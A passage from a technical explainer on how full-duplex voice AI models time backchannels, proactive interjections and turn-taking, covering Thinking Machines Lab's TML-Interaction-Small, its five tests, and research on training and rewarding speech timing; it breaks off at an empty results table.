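Ward tested the rule on 68 minutes of English conversation in which listeners gave 359 backchannels. The rule predicted 172 of them (48%), but only 18% of its 936 predictions were right. Random predictions with similar spacing matched 22% of the backchannels and were right 13% of the time. A rule triggered by 150 milliseconds of silence, the kind of cue a voice activity detector supplies, predicted 46% and was right only 10% of the time. The pitch rule did better in Japanese, where it predicted 56% of backchannels and was right 34% of the time.

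These accuracy figures understate how well the rule works. Backchannels are mostly optional, so a prediction counts as wrong whenever the listener happened to stay quiet, even if a murmur would have been welcome. In the Japanese recordings, Ward attributed about half of the wrong predictions to differences between listeners.

He also tried the rule on live speakers, mostly over the telephone. A human accomplice started each conversation and then fell silent, and the computer took over, playing randomly chosen recordings of the accomplice saying "uh-huh" or "mm". People who listened in could generally tell backchannels timed by the rule from randomly timed ones, which sounded odd. The speakers apparently seldom noticed when the sounds came, or whether they came at all. An earlier Japanese system worked well enough that speakers sometimes believed they were talking to a human, as Ward (1996)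 reports in *Using prosodic clues to decide when to produce back-channel utterances*.

### How full-duplex models produce them

A full-duplex model needs no separate rule for backchannels. In a design like TML-Interaction-Small's, "mm-hmm" would be two or three micro-turns of speech with silence on either side, and the model could learn from recordings when to say it. Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) say in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* that recent models learn backchannels this way, as a by-product of training on conversation.

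Suitable recordings are scarce, however, because each speaker has to be on a separate channel. Developers supplement them with synthetic speech, which contains only the backchannels that someone has added. *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026) describes PersonaPlex, a model trained largely on such speech, as "sparse in back-channeling".

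Developers can have a language model write in the backchannels. The *DuplexGen* instructions tell the model to choose one of ten sounds, prefer the mildest that fits, and use "mhm" if uncertain. *CharDuplex* (2026) has similar instructions for where to put the sound. It must not answer a question, interrupt an unfinished thought or endorse unsafe content. The ban on endorsing is sensible, because people readily hear "yeah" as agreement. Schegloff suggests this is because people often lead into a disagreement with "what?" or "huh?", so a listener who passes up the chance to say one of these seems to agree.

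Other developers give backchannels a dedicated token, a special symbol in the model's output that triggers the sound. In *DuplexCascade* (2026), a language model receives the user's speech as text in short slices. When it produces the backchannel token, the system plays a ready-made clip picked at random. Ward suspects that the acoustic details of these sounds carry meaning, with an "m" suggesting contemplation, breathiness suggesting deference and an abrupt ending suggesting coldness. If he is right, a clip picked at random may convey the wrong attitude.

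Züfle and colleagues attach a small extra network to PersonaPlex. At each time step, it reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that a backchannel should start next. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the program inserts a backchannel token and the model chooses the word. The model cannot insert the token itself, so a developer can get more backchannels by lowering the threshold, without retraining. But at the setting that produced the most backchannels, the model also took the turn more often when the user had only paused.

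Twelve people then rated short clips for how appropriate the backchannels were. Clips with the original human backchannel averaged 4.34 out of 5, clips with the model's averaged 4.37, and clips with the human sound moved to a random place averaged 3.77. By that measure, the timing problem is close to solved, at least for English in short clips. The raters were judging how the backchannels sounded to an outsider, so their scores don't show whether the model had followed the speaker.

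Timing that works in English will not work in every language. In Ward's rule for Japanese, the backchannel comes 350 milliseconds after the low pitch, half the delay in his English rule. *Backchannel Facts*, a page he wrote for language learners at the University of Texas at El Paso, describes backchannels as very common in Japanese, fairly common in English and Arabic, and much less common in Chinese and Finnish. A model that backchannels at a Japanese rate might seem impatient to a Finn, and one with Finnish habits might leave a Japanese user wondering whether the connection had dropped.

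The cues for backchannels also differ between languages. *Multilingual and Continuous Backchannel Prediction* (2025) describes a model trained on about 300 hours of two-person conversation. It relied more on the most recent words in Japanese, and more on intonation and the length of silences in English and Chinese. When trained on two of the languages, it had only limited success on the third. The sounds don't translate neatly either. Soltani and Boulianne note in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) that the function of French "ouais" or "d'accord" depends on context and intonation, and Ward's list of common German backchannels includes "nein".

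### What Thinking Machines claimed

Thinking Machines Lab said very little about backchannels. Its announcement lists five capabilities, and acknowledging the user is not one of them. The closest is dialog management. A model would need it to backchannel well, but could manage dialog without ever backchanneling. The announcement mentions "backchanneling" once, in a note on earlier research into video models, as one of the things a system that speaks aloud must coordinate its speech with, along with turn-taking and interruptions. The note describes this as a difficulty and doesn't claim that the lab's models can do it.

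The company describes the model acknowledging speech in only one test, where the model watches a video and speaks when the answer to a question appears. The testers left two seconds of silence after the spoken instructions so that the model could acknowledge them. Because the instructions had already ended, this acknowledgement was an ordinary reply rather than a backchannel.

Full-Duplex-Bench, a public test of conversational behaviour, includes a "user backchannel" scenario in which the user murmurs while the model is talking and the model should carry on. *DuplexSLA* (2026) gives an example from a different model. When the user says "that's right" partway through the assistant's long answer in Chinese, the model labels the remark a backchannel and continues its sentence. Thinking Machines published only an average over four scenarios, so its score on this one is unknown.

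Some coverage claimed more than the company had. VentureBeat wrote that the design enables the model to "backchannel while a user speaks", and imagined a customer-service bot saying "I see" to a frustrated caller. *Thinking Machines debuts a new type of model*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, also listed backchannelling as something the design allows. DeepLearning.AI's longer article, *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, did not list it among the model's features and mentioned "uh huh" only in connection with the benchmark.

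The claim is a reasonable inference from the design, since a model that can speak during the user's turn can say "mm-hmm" then. Whether this model does, and at the right moments, depends on its training, which the company has not disclosed. VentureBeat's account of the announcement video mentions quick reactions to cues and a bar chart drawn during the conversation, but no acknowledgements.

### Whether a machine's "mm-hmm" misleads

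The best-known machine "mm-hmm" dates from May 2018, when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played developers a recording of Duplex, a system that makes bookings by telephone. Duplex called a hair salon, and when the receptionist asked it to give her one second, it said "mm-hmm". The developers laughed. The receptionist gave no sign that she knew the caller was a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected that Duplex used "um"s and "ah"s to deceive the person on the line. Google's engineers had explained that such hesitations made the system sound more natural and signalled that it was still processing. Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, and by the end of June Duplex was introducing itself to businesses as Google's automated booking service.

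Oddly, that "mm-hmm" was not a backchannel in the strict sense. The receptionist had finished her turn, and Duplex was agreeing to wait. It did wait, so the sound was honest as far as it went. It helped to hide the fact that the caller was a machine, and an announcement at the start of the call deals with that. Someone using a voice assistant today usually knows what they are talking to. They can still be wrong about whether it has understood them, and the argument that its "mm-hmm" misleads them has four premises:

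- People take "mm-hmm" as a sign that the listener has understood them so far.
- A machine can say it at the right moment without having understood.
- People act on the sign, for example by moving on without explaining further.
- Leading people to act on a false sign misleads them, even if nobody intends it.

People may be wrong to read so much into the sound. Schegloff holds that "uh huh" at best claims understanding and does not show it. Most people have said "mm-hmm" while reading something else, and have caught others doing it. A continuer also has a narrower meaning, that the speaker has not finished and should go on, and a machine can convey that truthfully. But people talking face to face can check a claim of understanding against the listener's eyes and expression. With a voice assistant they have only the sound, so they have more reason to rely on it.

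Ward's telephone system shows that a machine can time its murmurs well without understanding anything. But a full-duplex language model has at least processed the user's words before it responds, and people can test whether its murmurs depend on them. A user could say, in an even voice, "I put the letter in the oven so it would get there by Tuesday." A reply of "mm-hmm" would suggest that the model isn't following, though it could also be politeness. *DuplexAct* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which the model has to express acknowledgement or uncertainty, as appropriate, and then say something consistent with that response. A model that murmurs "right" and later shows that it misunderstood would fail the second part.

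There is less evidence that people act on a machine's "mm-hmm". Ward's callers seldom noticed the sounds, which suggests they didn't rely on them much, although people can respond to things they don't notice. Bavelas and colleagues found that storytellers falter when a listener isn't following, but in their second experiment this happened even though the listeners kept making most of their generic murmurs. An "mm-hmm" on its own may therefore reassure a speaker less than the argument assumes.

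The claim about intention seems right, since a stopped clock misleads people without lying to them. The responsibility lies with the developers, who decide what the machine does when it fails to understand. In *DuplexGen*, "mhm" is the fallback when it is unclear which sound fits best, which is harmless in itself. It would be harmful if a model trained on such conversations learned to say "mhm" whenever it failed to understand.

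So the argument succeeds against some machines and fails against others, depending on what else they say. Suppose, for illustration, that a user is 80% sure the model is following. If the model says "mm-hmm" 90% of the time when it has understood and 90% of the time when it hasn't, hearing the sound tells the user nothing, and they should remain 80% sure. If it says "mm-hmm" only 30% of the time when it is lost, and otherwise asks a question, the user should become about 92% sure:

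(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

The model has to be willing to say "Sorry, which landlord?" when it loses track, and a disclosure at the start of the call is no substitute for that. Asking interrupts the user, so it would be tiresome if the model asked about every unclear detail of somebody's weekend. But when the user is dictating a list of medicines, the model should ask about anything unclear.

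## Proactive interjection: speaking because of what the model hears, sees or times

A model can make a proactive interjection in response to a word, a visible event or the passage of time. It can do so after ten minutes of silence, whereas it can backchannel only while the user is talking.

Thinking Machines showed all three triggers in its demonstration videos. In one, the model keeps a running tally of animal words such as "deer" and "sheep" while the user talks, according to PCWorld's *AI voice chat sucks. This startup thinks it’s cracked it* (2026). In another, it speaks up when a woman slouches in her chair, and in a third it keeps a countdown. A trigger can also combine sound and sight. *OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark for models that follow live video, pairs each user instruction with the moments when the model should respond, and many of those moments depend on both the soundtrack and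 the picture.

Delivering a search result a minute after the user asked for it is a borderline case of proactive interjection. The model speaks when no turn has just ended, but it is completing an earlier reply rather than reacting to something it heard, saw or timed.

Researchers who study video use "proactive" in a narrow sense. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) defines a proactive question as one whose evidence lies in the future, so asking it starts a period of monitoring. "Tell me when a red car pulls up" is proactive, but "What colour is that car?" is not if the car is already in view. On this definition somebody always asks first, whereas most people would take a proactive assistant to be one that acts without being asked.

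### Why "Sure thing!" comes before silence

In the push-up example from Thinking Machines Lab, the assistant has an audio-only harness, which uses only sound to determine when the model runs. The harness runs the model when the user finishes the request, and the model replies "Sure thing!", which is reasonable because there are no push-ups to count yet. The user then does twenty push-ups without speaking, so the harness never runs the model again.

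The system may receive camera images throughout the exercise, but a change in the image does not make the model run. If the user asks "How many was that?" afterwards, the harness runs the model again, and the model may give the right total if the system has kept enough of the video. But the user wanted to hear the numbers while exercising.

A designer can fix this without building a new kind of model. *SimplePro* (2026) describes software that runs an ordinary vision-language model repeatedly as a video plays, with no extra training. Each time, the model receives the user's request, recent frames, notes on earlier events and its previous answers, and it returns either an answer or "no". A system like that could count push-ups if it ran often enough. The silence after "Sure thing!" therefore comes from a harness that responds only to sound. In May the company knew of no commercial service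 that could speak up about a change in the picture. *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Gemini Live among the systems that can now watch for something the user has specified.

### What the people in the videos had asked for

In the company's best-documented video, the user had asked for the interjections. A woman mispronounces "acai" and then deliberately makes the false claim that acai bowls come from Argentina. The model corrects her both times, "as instructed", according to PCWorld.

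The posture video is harder to classify because neither source describing it says whether Tessa asked to be told when she slouched. A web page titled *Audio Interjection Thinking Machines Lab* reproduces the company's caption, which describes AI that "chimes in when needed", for example when it notices Tessa slouching. Peters (2026), in *Here's what Mira Murati's AI company is up to*, a report for The Verge, describes the same demonstration as telling someone when they're slouching. The company's other examples of this kind, such as "tell me when I've written a bug in my code", begin with a request. It is therefore safest to treat the video as evidence that the model can recognise a slouch and speak up about it, but not that it can decide for itself that someone's posture is worth mentioning.

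Some reporters missed the distinction. Financial Express' *Why Mira Murati’s Interaction Models is the next big thing in AI* imagines the model catching errors "without you asking" as a user writes code. The user would still have to ask once, but not again at every bug.

The clearest published example of an unrequested warning comes from a different system, AURA 2.0, which Li and colleagues built at Huawei and two Hong Kong universities. In the example, a user says that they want to get home early but that traffic seems heavy, and the model advises them to stay safe and look out for big trucks. A video of the road then plays, and the user says nothing more. After 66 seconds the model says, "Watch out, there's a large Amazon truck right in front of you." Twelve seconds later it recommends a steady speed and a safe distance. The user had not asked for either remark or mentioned trucks, so the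 model was following up its own earlier advice.

### The company's five tests

Thinking Machines built two tests and adapted three existing ones. Its announcement presents the results in charts, and *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration*, an online summary, lists them as numbers. The comparison model is OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 on its lowest reasoning setting. Thinking Machines reports that every other model it evaluated did about as badly as GPT-Realtime-2 or worse, even with more reasoning, and either stayed silent or gave wrong answers.

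| Test | Trigger | What the model must do, and when | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | Elapsed time | Say the right thing within a set window | 64.7 | 4.3 |
| CueSpeak | The user's words | Say the right thing within a set window, while the user is talking | 81.7 | 2.9 |
| RepCount-A | A repeated movement | Give a count within one of the total, after the second-to-last repetition | 35.4 | 1.3 |
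| ProactiveVideoQA | A moment that answers a question | Answer correctly and promptly | 33.5 | 25.0, the score for silence |
| Charades | An action that begins and ends | Say "start" and "stop" on time | 32.4 | 0 |

In TimeSpeak, the user tells the model in advance when to speak. For example, one user asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds, for breathing practice, until they say stop. Each example has one expected meaning and one time window, and a language model judge gives credit only if the response matches both.

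CueSpeak uses the same grading, but the cue is something the user says. In the company's example, the user asks for the correct word whenever they slip into another language. Someone who says "then we took the *Zug* to Berlin" should hear "train" without having to stop. The company designed the examples so that a model has to talk at the same time as the user to get full marks. GPT-Realtime-2 waits for the user to finish, so a low score was almost inevitable, and it got 2.9. The result confirms that the two models have different designs, but a comparison with another full-duplex model would have been a better test of TML-Interaction-Small.

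RepCount-A consists of videos of people repeating a movement. The model hears "Please count out reps for" and the name of the exercise, and then the video plays. The company scores the last number the model says after the second-to-last repetition and accepts it if it is within one of the true total. If the video shows twelve push-ups, the model passes if its last number after the eleventh is 11, 12 or 13. A guess at the start doesn't count, but a model could skip from two to ten along the way and still pass. Even so, TML-Interaction-Small failed on almost two-thirds of the videos.

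In ProactiveVideoQA, the answer to a question becomes available at some point during a video. A synthetic voice tells the model to stay quiet until a new moment answers the question and then to answer concisely. The company muted the videos and printed any subtitles on the picture, so the model had to rely on sight. The score, called PAUC, gives correct answers more credit when they are prompt and penalises wrong ones. A model that stays silent throughout scores 25.0 out of 100. *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration* uses that figure for comparison and lists no separate score for GPT-Realtime-2.

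A score of 33.5 is not far above what a model would get by staying silent. Li and colleagues list results for the test's four categories of video, using the same balance between correctness and speed. People scored between 38 and 54, and AURA 2.0 between 42 and 59. Those figures are not directly comparable with the company's, which come from an adapted version with spoken questions and no soundtrack. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, also beat the human participants in three of the four categories, so a model can evidently outscore people on this test without having better judgement about when to speak.

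In Charades, the model must say "start" when a person begins an action and "stop" when they finish. The score is the time that the model's interval shares with the real one, divided by the total time the two cover. Suppose someone drinks from a cup between seconds 10 and 20, and the model says "start" at 15 and "stop" at 25. The intervals share 5 of the 15 seconds they cover, which gives a score of 33. TML-Interaction-Small's average was about the same. It may have been several seconds late on most videos, or almost perfect on a third of them and useless on the rest, and the average doesn't show which. A user could learn to allow for a regular delay, but not for a model that works one time in three.

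Smaller delays also matter when an event is brief. Goedecke, in a critical blog post titled *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, points out an uncomfortable half-second lag at some moments in the company's demonstration. That lag would matter little in a breathing exercise, but someone could finish a quick push-up in that time.

### Obeying a delayed request

Outsiders cannot easily check the two highest scores, because TimeSpeak and CueSpeak are internal tests. The company used an AI judge to score both and does not describe any human check of the judge's decisions. The company names several research systems that decide when to respond to video but gives no scores for them.

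A more basic limit is that all five tests begin with a standing instruction that tells the model what to watch or listen for and what to say. A model that never spoke unless a user had told it to could get full marks. The tests therefore measure how well a model carries out a delayed request, not whether it can tell when an unrequested remark would be welcome. PCWorld describes a video in which the model waits while its partner takes a sip of coffee mid-sentence, but none of the five tests is designed to measure that kind of restraint over a whole conversation.

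Thinking Machines could reasonably answer that requested interjections are the ones people need. Someone doing push-ups wants a count, and someone learning Spanish wants corrections. The user has chosen the subject, expects the interruption and can cancel it. Testers can also find mistakes more easily by comparing what the model did with what the user requested.

That suits counting, timing and coaching. It is less suited to needs the user did not foresee, such as a warning about a pan they have forgotten on the stove. Yet the company's own case for interaction models starts from the claim that people usually can't set out everything they want in advance.

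Users also can't count on being able to cancel a request. Li and colleagues report results from IPIBench, a benchmark in which users cancel or change their requests. People handled cancellations correctly 98% of the time, while the best model listed did so 38% of the time. The list doesn't include the newest commercial models or TML-Interaction-Small, so the best systems may now do better. Still, a standing instruction is less safe when users can't reliably end it, because a model that keeps correcting someone's Spanish after they have said "that's enough" is making unrequested interjections.

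Many standing instructions are also incomplete. A user may say "tell me when he leaves" when there are two men in the room. *AskStream* (2026) lets a model wait, answer or ask the user a question while watching a video. It instructs the model to ask only when it lacks essential information that it could not get by watching longer. In this case, the model should ask "Which one?" straight away.

### From text on a screen to a voice in the room

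Several research groups had built models that decide when to respond to video before Thinking Machines announced its own. MMDuet2, from Peking University, learned when to reply through trial and reward, as Machine Heart's *Proactive Interaction for Video Multimodal Models* explains. StreamBridge uses a small additional model to decide when a larger one should answer. AURA, the predecessor of AURA 2.0, can answer a question immediately, later, or several times as the video continues.

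Models have had difficulty waiting for the right moment to speak. The PhoStream benchmark includes questions that can be answered only after something happens later in the video. On those questions, MMDuet2 answered too early 29% of the time and gave no answer 59% of the time, according to Li and colleagues. AURA 2.0 answered too early about 1% of the time but gave no answer 24% of the time.

MMDuet2 and StreamBridge produce text. Thinking Machines Lab argues that speech is harder because it takes time to say and can overlap with the user's own. A written warning appears all at once and stays on the screen. The warning about the Amazon truck has 14 syllables and takes nearly three seconds to say. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 40 metres in that time, so "Truck ahead" would be far better. *Proact-VL* (2026) reports that models of this type tend to give long, late responses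 once something triggers them, which makes them unsuitable for live commentary.

The company considers AURA the closest of these systems to its own. AURA can talk, but it converts the user's speech to text, passes the text to a video model and converts the reply back to speech. AURA 2.0 still works this way. It examines video in one-second chunks, and if a new chunk calls for a remark while it is talking, it drops the old remark and starts the new one.

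The model then keeps the full text of the abandoned remark in its record of the conversation, including the words nobody heard. Suppose it is saying "The soup is ready, but the handle is hot" and stops after "ready" because the doorbell rings. Its record shows that it has already warned the user about the handle. The model uses that record to avoid repeating itself, so it might never give the warning aloud. A text-only system would not have this problem, because the whole message would be on the screen.

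AURA 2.0 also cannot listen, watch and speak at once. Li and colleagues would like a future version to help with piano practice, for example, by hearing a wrong note, seeing which finger caused it and adjusting the advice it was already giving. Full-duplex speech is meant for this, so TML-Interaction-Small could in principle do it, but none of Thinking Machines' five tests requires a model to use sound and video together in this way.

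### Remarks that nobody requested

Li and colleagues trained AURA 2.0 to start conversations without being asked, and they know of no earlier model trained to do this. They tested this ability on 25 videos. In one version of the test, the model had no earlier conversation to go on. It made 173 remarks, of which an AI judge rated 93 good, 65 neutral and 15 bad. A bad remark contained a basic factual error, pointless repetition or something harmful. The model typically spoke 3.5 times a minute. At that rate, and with the same mix of ratings, it would make 210 remarks an hour, about 79 of them neutral and 18 bad.

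In the other version, the model first received a short conversation, as in the truck example. Annotators had marked one stretch of each video where a remark would help, and the model spoke during 20 of the 25 marked stretches. The judge gave its remarks in those stretches an average of 4.1 out of 5. But the model made about three remarks a minute throughout the videos, and those outside the marked stretches did not affect its quality score.

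This scoring favours talk because, in the version without a conversation, a video scores zero if the model says nothing, even when nothing was worth mentioning. Two people reviewed the judge's ratings and found none unreasonable, but they were not using the model while doing something else, such as driving or cooking. A remark can be accurate and specific enough to count as good but may still be unwelcome if it is the fourth in a minute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the value of such remarks depends on each person's preferences about topic, timing and frequency.

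The truck warning shows that a model sometimes needs information about the user as well as the scene before it speaks. A driver can normally see a large truck directly in front of them, so the warning helps only if they have not noticed it, which a road-facing camera cannot establish. A second camera might show the driver looking at a phone, which would justify even a curt interruption. After hearing several warnings, a driver may also assume that the road is clear when the model is silent, but the model missed 5 of the 25 marked opportunities.

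Interjecting in a meeting is difficult because the model has more than one listener. Semafor's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines previews interaction models* describes the company's pitch as models that join in by "interrupting and adding context as a human might". Suppose Ana tells her colleagues that sales rose last quarter, and the model has information that a single large order accounts for the rise. Saying so aloud would add true and relevant context, but it would also interrupt Ana in front of everyone, perhaps just before she was going to mention the order herself. Her colleague Ben may have set up the model and asked it to add context, but Ana did not. A line of text in the shared notes would give the group the same information and let her finish.

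The company's "Coach in your ear" video suggests another solution. According to the caption reproduced in *Audio Interjection Thinking Machines Lab*, the model makes suggestions in Mianna's earbud when it senses that she needs help in a conversation with Saurabh. Saurabh cannot hear them, so the model can interject without interrupting him, but Mianna has to follow two voices at once. If she put the earbud in to get help, she agreed to receive suggestions but gave no standing instruction about when the model should make them or what they should be.

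A remark that the user asked for can still embarrass a bystander who hears it. Suppose a user has asked the model to mention anything interesting it sees, and a colleague walks in with coffee down his shirt. "Your colleague has spilled coffee on himself" is accurate, specific and requested, but the colleague hears it too. The model should wait until he has left, or put the remark on the screen. To do that, it has to notice who is within earshot, because the user will seldom say. In a talk that AI Engineer (2023) describes, Whitmore similarly points out that computers that respond only to language miss gaze, gesture and expression.

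Waiting would be wrong if the colleague were about to step on broken glass, because he would be the person who most needed to hear the warning. Waiting would often be wrong for a blind user too. A remark about a bystander, such as "The man on your left is holding out his hand", is useless once the man has put his hand down.

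## How a model learns when to speak and when to keep silent

While its user talks for a minute, TML-Interaction-Small has to choose silence 300 times, once in each 200-millisecond micro-turn. If it gets 1% of those choices wrong, it makes three unwanted remarks a minute. To make only one unwanted remark every ten minutes, it must get no more than one choice in 3,000 wrong, or about 0.03%.

These figures are averages. To calculate how likely a user is to go undisturbed for a given time, we also have to assume that the choices are independent, so that each carries the same risk of error whatever came before. At a 1% error rate, the chance of an undisturbed minute is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At one error in 3,000, the chance of ten undisturbed minutes is still only 37%.

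Real errors probably aren't independent. A model is unlikely to start speaking in the middle of a user's word, so most of the risk is in the pauses. If a user stops to think six times a minute and all three false starts fall in those pauses, the model interrupts half of them.

A useless model can also have a low error rate. If a model should speak up 15 times in ten minutes but never speaks, it still makes the right choice in 99.5% of its micro-turns. Training has to steer the model away from constant silence too.

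### Telling one pause from another

In the company's animal-counting video, a woman tells a story while the model counts the animals in it. According to Lily Zhang's *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model*, the model counts one as soon as she says "deer", stays silent at "farm" and counts again at "sheep". When she stops to drink, the model waits. A voice activity detector would get both parts wrong, because it would trigger a response only when she stopped talking. If the drink takes four seconds, the model has to choose silence 20 times in a row. At an error rate of 1% per choice, it would interrupt almost one in five such pauses.

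A pause for thought, a pause before a self-correction and a pause that invites a reply can sound alike, but people treat them differently. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had annotators label what the speaker wanted at 9,728 points, most of them in recordings of real conversations. People replied within a second 78% of the time after a turn that sought an immediate answer, but 12% of the time after one that called for reflection. Annotators found silence acceptable in 5% of cases where the speaker sought an immediate answer, 40% of cases where the turn called for reflection, and 90% of cases where the speaker was still holding the floor, for example while taking a drink.

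The conversation up to that point left the speaker's intention unclear in 38% of cases. Information about how that person usually talks resolved more than half of these, but a model has no such information about a new user. The eleven voice systems that Shamsaie and Modarressi tested made almost no use of it. Their timing barely changed when they received a profile of a speaker with the opposite habits.

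Self-correction adds a problem that waiting alone does not solve. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test that uses recordings of human speakers, separates self-corrections from pauses. Pauses test whether a system can tell that the turn has not ended, and self-corrections test whether it replaces the old information with the new. If the storyteller says "a deer, no, an elk", the count should stay at one. A model that counted at "deer" would still have the right total, but a model asked to name each animal in Spanish would already have said the wrong word.

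Invitations to reply are easier to handle when the speaker wants an answer. But people also say "can you believe it?" in the middle of a story without wanting one, and a model that replies interrupts them by mistake.

### Copying recorded conversations

The most direct way to teach timing is to have a model imitate conversations recorded with each speaker on a separate channel. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier models trained this way. dGSLM learned from 2,000 hours of telephone calls, without text, by predicting the sound on both channels. Moshi learned first from 7 million hours of audio, then from 2,000 hours of calls and more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. Each model speaks by predicting the speech on its own channel, so developers have no separate decision to speak that they can inspect or overrule.

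Imitating recorded conversations teaches a model how often people start talking at similar-sounding moments. But a person who starts talking usually has a reason, such as a memory or an objection, that the recording doesn't contain. A model can therefore match the human rate of interruption and still interrupt at the wrong moments. The recordings also show people talking as equals, and few include an instruction like "interrupt when I say something wrong".

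Learning to answer also seems easier than learning to wait. *D2* (2026) describes a method for converting turn-based models into full-duplex ones. In a public test, one of the resulting models replied after 99% of finished turns but kept quiet in only 21% of pauses within a turn.

### Giving silence its own symbol

Other developers make the decision explicit by adding control tokens, which the model learns to predict just as it predicts words. These work like the backchannel token but stand for other acts, such as staying silent or taking a turn to speak. Chen and colleagues at AveraLabs converted an existing turn-based model this way. They left its 30 billion parameters unchanged and trained about 97 million new ones, which took roughly 30 hours on one processor.

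Their model makes a choice every 80 milliseconds, or 750 times a minute, so a 1% error rate would mean seven or eight false starts a minute. A hand-written set of rules limits what it can choose:

- While silent, it can stay silent or take the floor.
- While speaking, it can say the next piece of a word, pause for a set time or yield the floor.
- During one of its own pauses, it has no choice to make until the pause ends.

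The rules prevent malformed output, such as a stray word while the model is supposed to be listening, but the model has to learn from examples when to start speaking.

Silence fills most of those examples, so Chen and colleagues gave each silent step a weight of 0.3 in training and each start or end of a turn a weight of 1.5. This discourages the model from always staying silent, but it also makes it more likely to speak when it is uncertain. Suppose people would start talking at one in ten moments like the present one, which is odds of 1 to 9. Because a start counts five times as much as silence, the model learns odds of 5 to 9, or a 36% chance of speaking, unless something else in training corrects it. In a public test, the finished model still took the turn in 17% of the synthetic pauses, compared with 58% for the next-best open model.

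Chen and colleagues made examples of overlapping speech by taking ordinary dialogues and moving some of the user's questions earlier, so that they began partway through the model's answer. They cut the answer off about a second later. They also added faint room noise to the user's channel, because a real room is never completely silent.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, also build conversations from separate dialogues and use control tokens for waiting and for being interrupted. Some of their interruptions are follow-up questions about a phrase in the model's answer, which they insert only after the model has said that phrase. They found that if a model merged the user's speech with its own at every step and was slow to stop when interrupted, the user's words could make the sentence it was still producing incoherent.

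These examples teach a model to stop for the user, and Chen and colleagues' examples also teach it to give backchannels. None of them include the model interrupting the user, so they can't teach it when to interrupt.

### A separate controller for timing

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, did collect examples of people interrupting. Their dataset, WildTurn, contains 2,981 hours of English conversation, nearly all of it real face-to-face talk and telephone calls. It labels every 40 milliseconds with one of five actions:

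- do nothing new
- take the floor after the other person has finished
- take the floor before they have finished
- give a backchannel
- stop, because the other person has broken in

A clip lasts up to two minutes and contains on average 2.3 interruptions, 1.7 backchannels and 3.6 ordinary changes of speaker. Pan and colleagues extended each label backwards from the moment the person began to speak, because people form the intention to talk before they make a sound.

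They used the data to train LPS-TC, a small controller that takes both audio channels as input and directs a separate speech model. They argue that a single model has to compromise between quick decisions about timing and careful thought about content, and that splitting the two jobs avoids this.

The controller also takes an instruction about style. When Pan and colleagues changed the instruction from "patient" to "assertive", the controller's average wait before an ordinary reply fell from 1.52 seconds to 0.49. Developers can use this instruction to adjust for the differences Tannen found in how much overlap people welcome.

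Pan and colleagues scored the controller with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the controller finds more real events and raises fewer false alarms. On recorded telephone calls it scored 0.54 for interruptions, or 0.60 with a style instruction. The instruction was partly a hint, because its wording was based on how often the people in that conversation had interrupted. As with Ward's pitch rule, the score probably understates the controller's accuracy, because speaking up is often optional.

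A larger limitation is that the controller learns from labels that depend mostly on when each person was making sound, so excitedly finishing a friend's sentence and correcting a date both count as interrupting. LPS-TC also receives only the last 20 seconds of audio and has a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. It can probably learn when people tend to interrupt, but it is poorly equipped to detect that a user has contradicted something they said two minutes earlier.

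### Rewarding the right choice

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. This suits timing, because developers can reward the result without specifying exactly when the model should act. But it can make what the model says worse. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier work had this problem, and limits training to short stretches around the moments that matter.

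In October, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, proposed a reward for a model that hears its user start to talk over it. The model should stop for an interruption, such as "wait, what about the price?", and carry on through an "uh-huh". The reward works as follows:

1. The user asks a question, the model starts to answer, and the user then says something. A label in the training data marks this as an interruption or a backchannel.
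2. Over the next two seconds, the model makes several choices between stopping and carrying on. It gives each choice a probability of stopping, p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_K.
3. The probability that it stops at some point in the two seconds is S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K).
4. After an interruption, training increases log S. After a backchannel, it increases log(1 − S).

One of the models they trained, Lychee-FD, chooses whether to keep talking or stop every 0.4 seconds, so it makes five choices in the window. If each choice has a 10% chance of being "stop", whatever the model hears, S is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. The model would then miss 59% of interruptions and wrongly stop for 41% of backchannels. It needs to raise the five probabilities when it hears an interruption and lower them when it hears a backchannel. If it raised them to 40% each for interruptions and lowered them to 1% each for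 backchannels, it would stop for 92% of interruptions and talk through 95% of backchannels.

The formula has the same form as the one for an undisturbed minute, but it holds even if the choices aren't independent. Each p is the chance that the model stops at that point given that it has carried on until then, so p can depend on everything that has happened so far.

GRPO, the usual method, has the model play out the same moment perhaps 16 times and compares the results instead of calculating S. If the model has only a 2% chance of stopping for a particular interruption, all 16 attempts will fail about 72% of the time. When they do, there is no success to compare them with, and the model learns nothing from one of its worst mistakes. Hu and colleagues' method calculates S, so the model still learns in these cases. Because the method uses the logarithm of S, it corrects the model most strongly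 when the model is most wrong.

They apply the same idea to starting an answer. In training, they also reward three of their four models for beginning an answer within two seconds after the user's question ends, for staying silent while the user is still asking, or for both. The table gives the results before and after training. In the last column, the user asks one question, hears the answer and then says nothing for 100 seconds.

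| Model | Stopped for interruptions | Stopped for backchannels | Spoke during the 100-second silence |
|---|---|---|---|
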